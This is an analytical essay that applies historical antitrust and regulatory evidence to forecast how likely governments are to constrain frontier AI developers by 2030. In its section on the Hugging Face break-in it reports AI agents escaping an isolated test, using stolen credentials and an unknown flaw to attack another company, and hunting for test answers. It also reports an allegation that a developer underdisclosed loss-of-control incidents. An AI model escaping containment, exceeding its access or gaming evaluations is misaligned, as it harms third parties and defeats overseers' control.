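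Companies can also win back some of what they lost once the public stops watching. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd–Frank. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. Technology companies began trying to weaken California's 2018 privacy law as soon as it passed. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had campaigned for the law, responded with a stricter ballot measure that legislators could strengthen but not weaken. About 56% of voters approved it in 2020.

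## Whether the constraints changed prices, competition and innovation

Economists disagree about how many of the famous American antitrust orders were effective. Reviews that looked mainly for lower prices found one success among 17 orders. Studies of patents found sizeable gains from three of the same orders. Counting only effective break-ups lowers the overall break-up rate from about 20% to between 3% and 11%.

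### Nine structural cases

Crandall reviewed nine cases that ended in structural remedies. Seven were break-ups, while the orders against Alcoa and the television networks only restricted the firms' business. He asked whether output rose and prices fell afterwards, as they should if an order reduces monopoly power, which is the ability to keep prices up by limiting output and entry. Where he had the data, he also looked at market shares, profits and share prices.

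The table also draws on Crandall and Winston (2003), in *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?*, who summarize six of the cases.

| Case | Order | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Break-up, 1911 | No clear change in crude oil prices |
| American Tobacco | Break-up, 1911 | Stable real cigarette prices; same profit rate in 1912–1949 as in 1898–1908 |
| Alcoa | Restrictions, 1950 | No measurable effect on real aluminium prices |
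| Paramount and other film companies | Break-up, by 1952 | Cinema prices up 36% from 1948 to 1958, against 20% for consumer prices overall |
| United Shoe | Conduct decree, 1953; break-up, 1969 | Lower market share by 1963, but no sign of cheaper machines |
| IBM | Conduct decree and partial break-up, 1956 | Share of punched cards down to 53% by 1962, as computers replaced them |
| Kansas City Star | Sale of broadcasting stations, late 1950s | Daily advertising rates up 52% from 1953 to 1969, against 37% for consumer prices |
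| Television networks | Restrictions, 1976–1980 | Big film studios' share of syndicated viewing up from 22.5% in 1971 to 36.9% in 1981 |
| AT&T | Break-up, 1982 | AT&T's share of long-distance revenue down from 90% in 1984 to 45% in 1997; lower rates |

Crandall counts only AT&T as a success, but several of the other outcomes are weak evidence of what the orders did. For example, television was drawing audiences away from cinemas in the 1950s, so ticket prices are a poor test of the Paramount break-up.

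Crandall's most formal test concerns the break-up of Standard Oil. Using yearly data for 1889–1917, he estimated how the output and real price of American crude oil depended on national income, electricity production and time trends, then checked whether either changed afterwards. The price was about 50 cents a barrel higher than expected, in 1958 dollars, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 60 cents to a rise of about $1.60, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Output was about 11 million barrels a year lower than expected, a difference close to statistical significance.

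Crandall's test also uses the price of crude oil, which is the wrong price for judging whether customers benefited. Standard Oil was the main buyer of crude, and breaking up a dominant buyer should raise the price it pays. Customers would have benefited through lower kerosene and gasoline prices, but Crandall lacked the yearly data to run the same test on those. The price of gasoline nearly doubled between 1909 and 1917, when cars and the First World War were increasing demand.

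The United Shoe evidence is more favourable than Crandall's summary suggests. He says the company gained about twice as much revenue as its four main rivals combined between 1954 and 1963, but his table gives gains of $15.4 million and $9.7 million, a ratio of 1.6. The rivals' combined revenue more than doubled, while United Shoe's rose by 19%.

United Shoe's rivals may have gained at its customers' expense. Crandall and Elzinga (2002), in *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, report that the company's lease prices rose during the decree. They suspect that it kept prices high to let competitors in, because it feared a harsher order at the ten-year review. If so, its falling market share would show that its dominance had weakened, but not that shoemakers were getting a better deal.

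### What investors expected

If a break-up destroys monopoly profits, the firm's shares should fall when investors learn of it. The economist Malcolm Burns tested this in 1977 and, according to Crandall, found that Standard Oil's shares gained more after the Supreme Court's 1911 ruling than they had lost when the government sued in 1906.

Crandall repeated the exercise by comparing the monthly return on Standard Oil's shares with the return predicted from movements in the whole market. The shares did 10.9% worse than predicted in the month of the suit, but only 5.8% worse over six months. They lost 3.8% when the trial court ruled in 1909 and recovered it within five months. They lost about 4% after the Supreme Court's ruling, measured to August 1911, the last month before the company split. The combined loss over the three periods was about 8%.

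Burns concluded that investors saw the break-up of Standard Oil as benign. One likely reason is that every shareholder received stock in all the successor companies. Crandall and Winston point out that this left the Rockefeller family's control undiluted, and common owners have little reason to make their companies compete. Another explanation, from Crandall, is that Standard Oil had already lost power in the new oil regions, so the break-up could not take that power away.

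Under either explanation, investors did not expect to lose much monopoly profit. But share prices also reflect everything else investors learned in those months, and some may have expected a harsher ruling. Investors can also be wrong about how successor companies will behave ten years later.

### AT&T and the simpler rule

Even in AT&T's case, Crandall thinks the break-up was unnecessary. The 1982 settlement also required local telephone companies to give every long-distance carrier connections as good as AT&T's own. He argues that this "equal access" rule produced the long-distance competition, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could have imposed it ten years earlier without breaking up the company.

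His evidence comes from two countries that did not break up their telephone companies:

- Canada opened long-distance calls to competition in late 1992 and required equal access. New carriers had 35% of the market by mid-1999.
- Britain did not require equal access. British Telecom still had about 73% of the market in 1998, some fourteen years after its first competitor entered.

Crandall says that new American carriers took 16 years to reach the 35% market share that Canada's reached in under seven. But he starts the American count in 1974, ten years before the break-up. From 1984, their share rose from 10% to 35% in six years, about the same pace as in Canada. The Canadian figures also measure minutes and the American ones revenue, so they are not strictly comparable. These problems weaken his claim that Canada was faster, but the similar pace still supports his main point that equal access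 can work without a break-up.

The more serious problem is that the FCC had not adopted the rule and was still resisting competition from MCI when the government sued. Regulators had also already spent decades trying conduct remedies, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer (*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, 2022). Crandall compares the break-up with the best policy available, but a forecaster needs to compare it with what the government would probably have done instead. By that standard, the suit was effective even if the same result was possible without a break-up.

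### Ten conduct remedies

Crandall and Elzinga reviewed ten conduct remedies, which they chose for importance and availability of data. They found little evidence that any of them helped consumers. Two of the ten, United Shoe and IBM, are also among Crandall's nine cases, so the two reviews cover 17 orders.

The reasons for failure varied. United Fruit was already withdrawing from growing bananas when the government sued it. The order against the grocery chain Safeway banned some price cuts that would have helped shoppers. Blue Chip supplied stores with trading stamps, which shoppers collected and exchanged for goods. The order against it made it open its scheme to more stores, but stamps were worth less than 1% of grocery sales, and the share of American supermarkets using them fell from 63% in 1965 to 15% in 1975.

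Crandall and Elzinga had both consulted for Microsoft, and they finished the paper in April 2002, while a judge was considering the company's conduct settlement. They drew their cases from Crandall's list of conduct remedies, and his own review covered structural ones. Neither review therefore sampled the cases he classified as compulsory licensing, although licensing provides some of the best evidence in favour of antitrust orders.

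### Patents after 1956 and 1984

In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment, and to split Western Electric into three. The Defense Department lobbied against this because it considered AT&T's group of companies, the Bell System, vital to national defence. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree that kept the Bell System together but required AT&T to stay out of other industries and license its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3% of all American patents then in force, and most came from Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented.

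Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on Bell's patents. New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so the researchers compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to closely matched patents owned by others. Citations from other companies rose by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 in total. The increase was 32% among young and small companies and individual inventors, and about 6% among large, old companies.

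The gains were all outside telecommunications, although the suit was about telephone equipment. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so free patents were of little use to other telephone manufacturers, which could not reach customers.

Licensing seems to have worked better against Xerox than against Bell. Timothy Bresnahan found that competitors entered the copier market after Xerox's 1975 settlement. This may be because offices were free to buy a competitor's copier, whereas Bell was both the main maker and the main buyer of telephone equipment.

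Crandall and Elzinga reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the 1956 decree. They think it may have harmed consumers by keeping AT&T out of computing, where it could have competed with IBM and later Microsoft. Both views could be right, because the patent study measures only what others built on Bell's inventions, not the products AT&T never made. Jamison (2026), in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, notes that IBM also accepted a decree in 1956, the year of the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. He says we can't know whether the decrees slowed AI, because history has no control groups. Watzinger and colleagues did have one for patents, but there is none for AI as a whole.

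The 1984 break-up of Bell increased innovation in telecommunications, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer. They compared fields where Bell had been active with similar fields where it had not. Patents in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the others (with a margin of error from 7% to 31%), or 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own patents fell by about 24%, but the number of important ones did not fall, and other companies gained many more patents than Bell lost.

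More direct signs of competition appeared too. The local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 but only 58% in 1986. The number of firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer ran a similar comparison for Standard Oil and found that patents in oil-related fields rose 14.9% after 1911. Crandall's null result on crude oil does not contradict this, since technology can improve without an immediate change in prices. But patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and they benefit customers only if someone turns them into better or cheaper products. The study of 1984 measures the effect of the whole settlement, including equal access, so it does not refute Crandall's argument for the simpler rule.

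### Antitrust suits in general

*Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (Babina, Barkai and colleagues, 2024) covers all 3,055 antitrust suits the Justice Department filed between 1971 and 2018. For suits aimed at past misconduct in industries with local customers, it compares each industry in the states a suit targeted with the same industry in other states. Employment rose by 5.4% and business formation by 4.1%.

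Babina and colleagues could not measure prices separately. Because employment rose by more than sales did, they infer that prices fell. This conflicts with a study of 25 price-fixing cases that Crandall and Winston cite, in which prices were on average 7% higher four years after the indictment. The local industries that Babina and colleagues studied are also quite unlike a dominant national company.

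Amorim Cabaço and Ravn (2025), in *Antitrust, Market Power, and U.S. Macroeconomic Outcomes*, found mixed results in a study of publicly listed firms, which are closer to that case. They examined federal cases from the mid-1950s to 2023. In the months after the government brought a case, the firm's shares fell by about 1% to 2% relative to what the market predicted. Markups, the gap between prices and costs, then fell in industries with more antitrust activity. Merger cases were followed by higher national output and more research spending. Other cases, including monopolization and price-fixing, were followed by lower output and less research spending.

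That last result is a reason not to assume that lower markups always mean more innovation. But it is weaker causal evidence than the comparison between states, because the government may bring more cases when the economy is already changing. It also combines monopolization suits with the much more common price-fixing cases.

### Why the findings conflict

The sceptics mostly compare prices in one market before and after an order, which mixes the order's effect with everything else that changed in those years, such as the arrival of television or a world war. The more favourable studies compare similar inventions, fields or states, which better estimates what would have happened anyway. They still depend on the comparison group being a good match. If telephone technology was about to advance rapidly in 1984 for other reasons, the 19% estimate is too high.

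The two sides also place the burden of proof differently. Crandall and his co-authors treat an order as a failure if they find no benefit, but the data from decades ago are sparse, so many real benefits would not show up. Their reviews show that hardly any of these orders demonstrably lowered prices, but they don't establish that the orders had no effect.

Sometimes neither approach can settle the question. Crandall and Winston think new aluminium producers would probably have entered after the Second World War even without the government's help, because demand had grown so much. That is plausible, but we can't test it because there was no comparable American aluminium industry that went without that help.

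### The threat of a suit

A suit may restrain a firm even if the government loses, and may also restrain firms that the government never sues. According to Watzinger and colleagues, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited the 1949 suit against AT&T with letting the independent semiconductor industry "really get started". He linked Bell's liberal licensing to the founding of the companies that led to Silicon Valley. Share prices and markups also fall after the government files a case, which suggests that firms respond before any verdict.

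Crandall and Winston suspect that antitrust law has some useful deterrent effect but found no evidence of one. They cite a 1966 study by George Stigler, who compared the same industries in the United States and England and concluded that the Sherman Act had reduced concentration only slightly. In 1933 the US government suspended the antitrust laws for some industries. If the threat of a suit had been holding prices down, they should have risen, but they did not. However, this was during the Depression, when firms had little room to raise prices.

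The economist Jonathan Baker replied that deterrence is significant. Crandall and Winston objected that his evidence was mostly old, and that fear of a suit can also discourage useful behaviour, such as cutting prices. United Shoe's high lease prices may be an example. Rates calculated from court orders may be too low because they leave out deterrence, but nobody knows by how much.

### The rate of effective constraint

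The seven break-ups Crandall examined give a rough idea of how often break-ups work. By a strict standard, a break-up is effective only if prices fell or output rose and there is good reason to credit the break-up order. Only the AT&T break-up meets that standard, a rate of one in seven (14%).

On a more generous reading, an increase in innovation or a loss of market share also counts as a pass. Standard Oil then passes because of the patent evidence, and United Shoe and IBM pass because they lost market share, although other causes may have contributed. With AT&T, four of the seven cases pass (57%). This count treats all the orders in a case as one constraint, because United Shoe's measured losses came before its break-up. American Tobacco, Paramount and the Kansas City Star fail on both readings.

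Multiplying these shares by the break-up rates from the older counts gives the chance of an effective break-up once the government has sued:

| Suits | Any break-up | Effective, strict reading | Effective, generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All monopolization suits | About 20% | 3% | 11% |
| Suits over conduct, without mergers | Under 10% | Under 1.5% | Under 6% |

These figures are rough because seven famous cases are not a random sample of break-ups. Even in a random sample, one success in seven would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. Crandall's list of divestitures also includes United Fruit and Blue Chip, and counting them as failures would lower the overall range from 3–11% to 2–9%.

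Of all 17 orders in the two reviews, including those that did not split a firm, one (6%) was effective on the strict reading and five (29%) on the generous one. The fifth is AT&T's 1956 decree, which stopped the company from withholding its patents but left its hold on telephone equipment intact. A forecaster who expects a binding order against a firm should therefore still expect that it will probably have no measurable effect.

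### If the aim is safety or political power

None of these studies measured accidents, misuse or political influence. An order meant to make AI safer would be effective if it prevented harm or changed a dangerous decision. Evidence might include a developer delaying a release after failing a required test, or developers under the rule having fewer serious incidents than similar ones outside it. A requirement to publish test results would be only a formal constraint if no developer acted differently because of it.

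After AT&T's break-up, more companies entered the industry and the pace of invention increased. If breaking up an AI developer had the same effect, it would increase competition, but anyone who wanted AI to advance more slowly for safety reasons would consider it harmful.

A constraint would have reduced a firm's political power if it left the firm less able to block laws or win special treatment. Standard Oil's owners lost little wealth, so they could still afford to buy influence, although separate companies may find it harder to lobby together. Prices and patents would not reveal such a change. A better measure would be how often the firm got its way with the government before and after the order. The Defense Department's support helped AT&T avoid a break-up in 1956, but Watzinger and Schnitzer report that William Baxter, who ran the later case for the Justice Department, resisted similar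 pressure before the 1982 settlement. Nobody has measured whether the 1956 decree contributed to this difference.

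## How frontier AI developers resemble and differ from the firms in the record

Compared with the firms in the record, frontier AI developers seem less likely to face a court-ordered break-up and more likely to face binding legislation. Several compete closely, which makes a monopolization suit hard to win, and their products change far faster than courts decide cases. But one developer's AI agents have attacked another company, and members of both parties in Congress have proposed laws in response, though none had passed by early December 2026.

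### Whether any developer is dominant

Leads in AI have been short. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals in September 2023, but that 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4 by November 2024. The paper also compares the leading models using ratings from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The chance that people prefer the answer of a model rated d points higher is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The top model was 37 points ahead of the second and 54 ahead of the fourth, so people would prefer its answer to the second's only 55% of the time and to the fourth's only 58% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

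Korinek and Vipra still thought the market might concentrate later. Large developers can spread the cost of training over more users, and a company that owns several stages of production, such as computing and finished products, may be able to shut out rivals.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, doubt this. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, or in symbols C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a quantity Q. Other legal scholars had argued that AI fits this description because, as with railroads, the initial investment is huge and each extra customer costs little. Goldstein and Salib make four main points in reply:

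- Developers already compete fiercely. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the world's best model within the past two to three years.
- Training is cheap relative to the market. GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was over $13 billion.
- The cost of reaching a given level of capability halves about every eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million (not counting earlier research), against more than $100 million for GPT-4. Free models typically match the best ones after about six months.
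- Developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so having more users' data gives a company little advantage.

The evidence of competition is strong, but the paper's forecast is less certain. The paper deliberately leaves out chips and cloud computing, which it acknowledges look more concentrated. Google also has power in search, where a court has found that it illegally maintained a monopoly.

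For now, close competition should make the government less likely to bring a monopolization suit over AI models, and less likely to win if it does. Competition gives developers much less protection from legislation. Congress separated banks and air mail carriers from other businesses without proving that any of them had a monopoly, and the first states to regulate electricity were those where power companies competed.

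A developer could also gain power over public decisions without dominating a market. Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 but compete so fiercely that they keep only 1% as profit. The companies would still be immensely powerful, because so much of the economy would depend on them.

### How much AI changes during a case

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models.

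Dividing the length of a legal process by 3.6 months gives the number of doublings that would fit into it. The table includes the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill whose main duties would start 18 months after it passed.

| Process | Years | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous American suits, filing to first outcome (median) | 7 | 23 | 10 million times |
| Google search case, filing to remedy | 4.9 | 16 | 80,000 times |
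| EU Digital Markets Act, proposal to first duties | 3.25 | 11 | 1,800 times |
| SAFE AI Act, passage to main duties | 1.5 | 5 | 32 times |
| Banking Act of 1933, passage to deadline | 1 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Air Mail Act of 1934, passage to deadline | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3 times |

The first row is not a forecast, because the trend may well break long before the horizon is 10 million times longer than today's. A horizon that long would cover tasks that take a person more than 100,000 years of full-time work. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, almost 12 doublings would fit into a seven-year case.

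Time horizons also measure only part of AI progress because they come from tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer's power may therefore grow more slowly than its models' time horizons.

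However, AI progress may be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't properly check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

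Fast progress in AI should lower the rate of court-ordered break-ups, because a judge who doubts that anyone can predict a market five years ahead will usually prefer an order that is easier to change. Fast progress should also make orders less effective, since an order written for one generation of models may not fit the next.

Fast progress weakens the argument that imitators will keep any developer from becoming dominant, because the same delay leaves them much further behind. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, a company six months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the figure is about 31%. The leader's larger advantage could eventually make a monopolization suit easier to win.

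### Whether governments will act in time

Those who expect governments to lag can point to the railroads, where Congress took 19 years to give the first federal commission power over rates. They can also cite Senator Adam Schiff, who says in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026) that Congress failed to act on social media and on foreign interference online. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026), eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

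The reply is that the stakes are higher this time, so politicians will move sooner. Schiff himself treats the earlier failures as a reason to hurry. Opinion in Congress has certainly moved fast on whether federal law should override state AI laws:

- In June, a bipartisan House draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
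- In September, Senate negotiators still wanted to override state laws, but they also wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- By December, none of the three main proposals would have overridden stronger state laws.

That is a large shift in six months, but only in proposals, and the railroad bills also piled up for years before one passed. The historical record gives the reply some support. After a war, crash or scandal, most constraints that came through a law or an executive order arrived within two years.

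Even two years may be too slow for AI. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete could double nearly seven times, from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work. The higher stakes are therefore a reason to raise the estimated chance of legislation, but a weaker reason to expect it in time to prevent serious harm.

### What governments can use to control developers

Chips are an obvious point of control because few companies make the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted sales of those chips to China since 2022. These rules bind Nvidia and other chip sellers, but an American developer can buy chips at home without a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended export licensing to the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May. A future administration could bring back such a rule without a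 new statute, so export controls raise the chance of a formal constraint, though mainly on foreign sales.

**Data centres** need building permits and large amounts of electricity. This gives local governments and utility commissions some of the power that cities once had over electric companies. But a developer can build in another state, while an electric company had to stay where its customers were. Controls on large data centres would also weaken over time. If training costs keep halving every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years, and more companies could train it at sites too small to attract attention.

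**Government contracts** can quickly be used to constrain a developer, as Anthropic found in early 2026. When it refused to lift its limits on military use, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies prioritise government orders. The supply chain risk label that followed formally restricted sales connected with defence work.

The case suggests that officials will act against a developer within weeks if they want something from it. But the Pentagon was trying to remove a company's restrictions on its models, so the case is poor evidence that the government would use its contracts to make AI safer.

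Emergency powers are strongest when Congress has granted them in advance, as it had for President Wilson's wartime takeovers but not for President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. No federal statute was written to stop a dangerous AI model. Passing one would considerably raise the chance of a developer being constrained quickly, because an official could then act without waiting for Congress or a long trial.

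### Reasons for governments to hold back

Rivalry with China is the most common reason for caution about slowing American developers. If Chinese developers are only about six months behind, the United States could lose its lead by pausing for longer than that. But Chinese progress might also slow during a pause, because some of it may depend on learning from American models.

As with the chartered companies, rivalry protects a firm only while its government believes the firm is helping. In early December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings about the diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion. Subpoenas for Nvidia's board looked likely, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The rivalry with China therefore lowers the chance that the government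 slows American developers, but raises the chance that it restricts their suppliers and foreign sales.

The economy's dependence on AI investment also discourages strict measures. Goldstein and Salib cite OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026, in which Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank invested. Amazon also sells computing power to AI companies and Nvidia sells them chips, so a rule that hurt OpenAI would hurt both investors too.

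Dependence on investment lowers the chance that AI developers will be constrained during a boom but may raise it after a crash. The East India Company accepted parliamentary oversight in 1773 because it needed a loan, and an AI developer that ran out of money might accept conditions it would now fight.

Companies sometimes lobby for regulation. Schiff says the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation". In October 2026, the press published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House, and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

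Electric companies once supported state commissions for similar reasons, and 29 states created them. The AI industry's support should make some federal AI law more likely to pass, but it makes the law less likely to have much effect.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and spent roughly two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no other effect on its customers.

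The harm was small compared with the disasters that led to earlier laws, but the incident has other features of an effective trigger. The story is easy to understand, and it has a victim and a company to blame. Politicians also had bills ready. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and members of the House introduced two relevant bills on 23 July:

- The FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
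- The AI Kill Switch Act would require the most powerful systems to have a way to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

Their sponsors can hardly have written them in two days, so the incident gave momentum to existing plans. It did not create them.

AI has not yet split the parties, unlike Exxon's climate research, which moved only Democrats. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. But *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no vote scheduled on that bill, on a Senate kill-switch bill or on Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

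The lack of a law by December is only weak evidence that Congress will ignore the incident, since less than five months had passed. The air mail scandal of 1934 led to a law in four months, but that was unusually fast.

AI developers may also produce many more incidents that could trigger regulation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, while disclosing only 27 publicly. Standard Oil and Facebook never produced incidents at that rate. More frequent incidents should raise the estimated chance of regulation, unless small ones become so common that people stop paying attention.

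### Bills, orders and lawsuits by December 2026

Each of the three main proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who tests the models and when:

- The **SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. One of its three sponsors is a Republican.
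- Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, with independent organizations helping to verify safety.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** also relies on independent organizations, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cite recent incidents, and Representative Sara Jacobs complains that companies "write their own rules" while their models hack others (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act's emergency power to stop a model would take effect almost immediately, which matters more than the 18-month delay when forecasting the first formal constraint. All three proposals will have to start over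 in January 2027, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins.

The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). But Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, so developers may have less freedom in practice than the order suggests.

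A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates federal AI policy and deals with the industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline is a formal constraint only if a law or contract backs it.

States have gone further. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Both are formal constraints, but neither requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and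 abroad.

| Action | Status in early December 2026 | Formal constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if it becomes law |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in the Senate | Yes, if it becomes law |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed in the House | Yes, if it becomes law |
| June executive order | In force | No, because review is voluntary |
| Task force's auditor deadline | Due 31 December | Not by itself |
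| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, on disclosure and reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Yes, once it starts |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed 16 November | Only if a judgment or settlement binds OpenAI |
| Nonprofits' suit against five developers | Filed 12 November | Only if a judgment or settlement binds them |

**California's suit** against OpenAI relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and does not allege monopolization. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI says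 it has cooperated and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found.

The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, which is the remedy most relevant to a forecast about control, and to take any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users instead.

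California sued less than seven weeks after it served a subpoena, whereas the Justice Department investigated Alcoa for three years before it sued. The California case could still take many years. Local governments in the state sued lead-paint makers in 2000, won at trial on a public nuisance claim, and didn't settle until 2019. The record of monopolization cases is a poor guide to whether California will win, since the state doesn't have to prove dominance, but it does show how long a defendant with money can keep a case going.

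**The nonprofits' suit** is more ambitious. Public Citizen and other groups want a court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger. They also rely on California's law against unfair business practices, which is harder for private plaintiffs to use because they must show they lost money or property. A win would be among the most drastic constraints in the record, but looks much less likely than a negotiated order in the state's case.

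**Antitrust law** could also hinder a voluntary slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver to let developers discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four developers, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

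Later that month, the White House announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). An accord does not by itself stop private antitrust suits. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An antitrust waiver would remove a legal limit on the developers, so it would not be a formal constraint. But it could let them agree to slow down together, which no developer can safely do alone if its rivals are only months behind.

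## Working out a forecast and testing published ones

The historical record suggests a probability well under 1% that a court will have broken up a developer's AI work by the end of 2030. It suggests about 23% for a federal law that lets officials block a model and about 5% for a public takeover. Those last two estimates could easily be several times too high or too low, because some of the inputs can't be counted from history and had to be assumed. Published forecasts of a takeover run from 4% to 65%, and the record doesn't support the higher ones.

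### From a count to a probability

Kovacic's 34 break-ups in 145 suits give a rate of p = 34/145, or 23.4%. With different judges or different luck, the same conditions might have produced 28 break-ups or 40. The standard error measures this kind of variation:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.234 × 0.766/145) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

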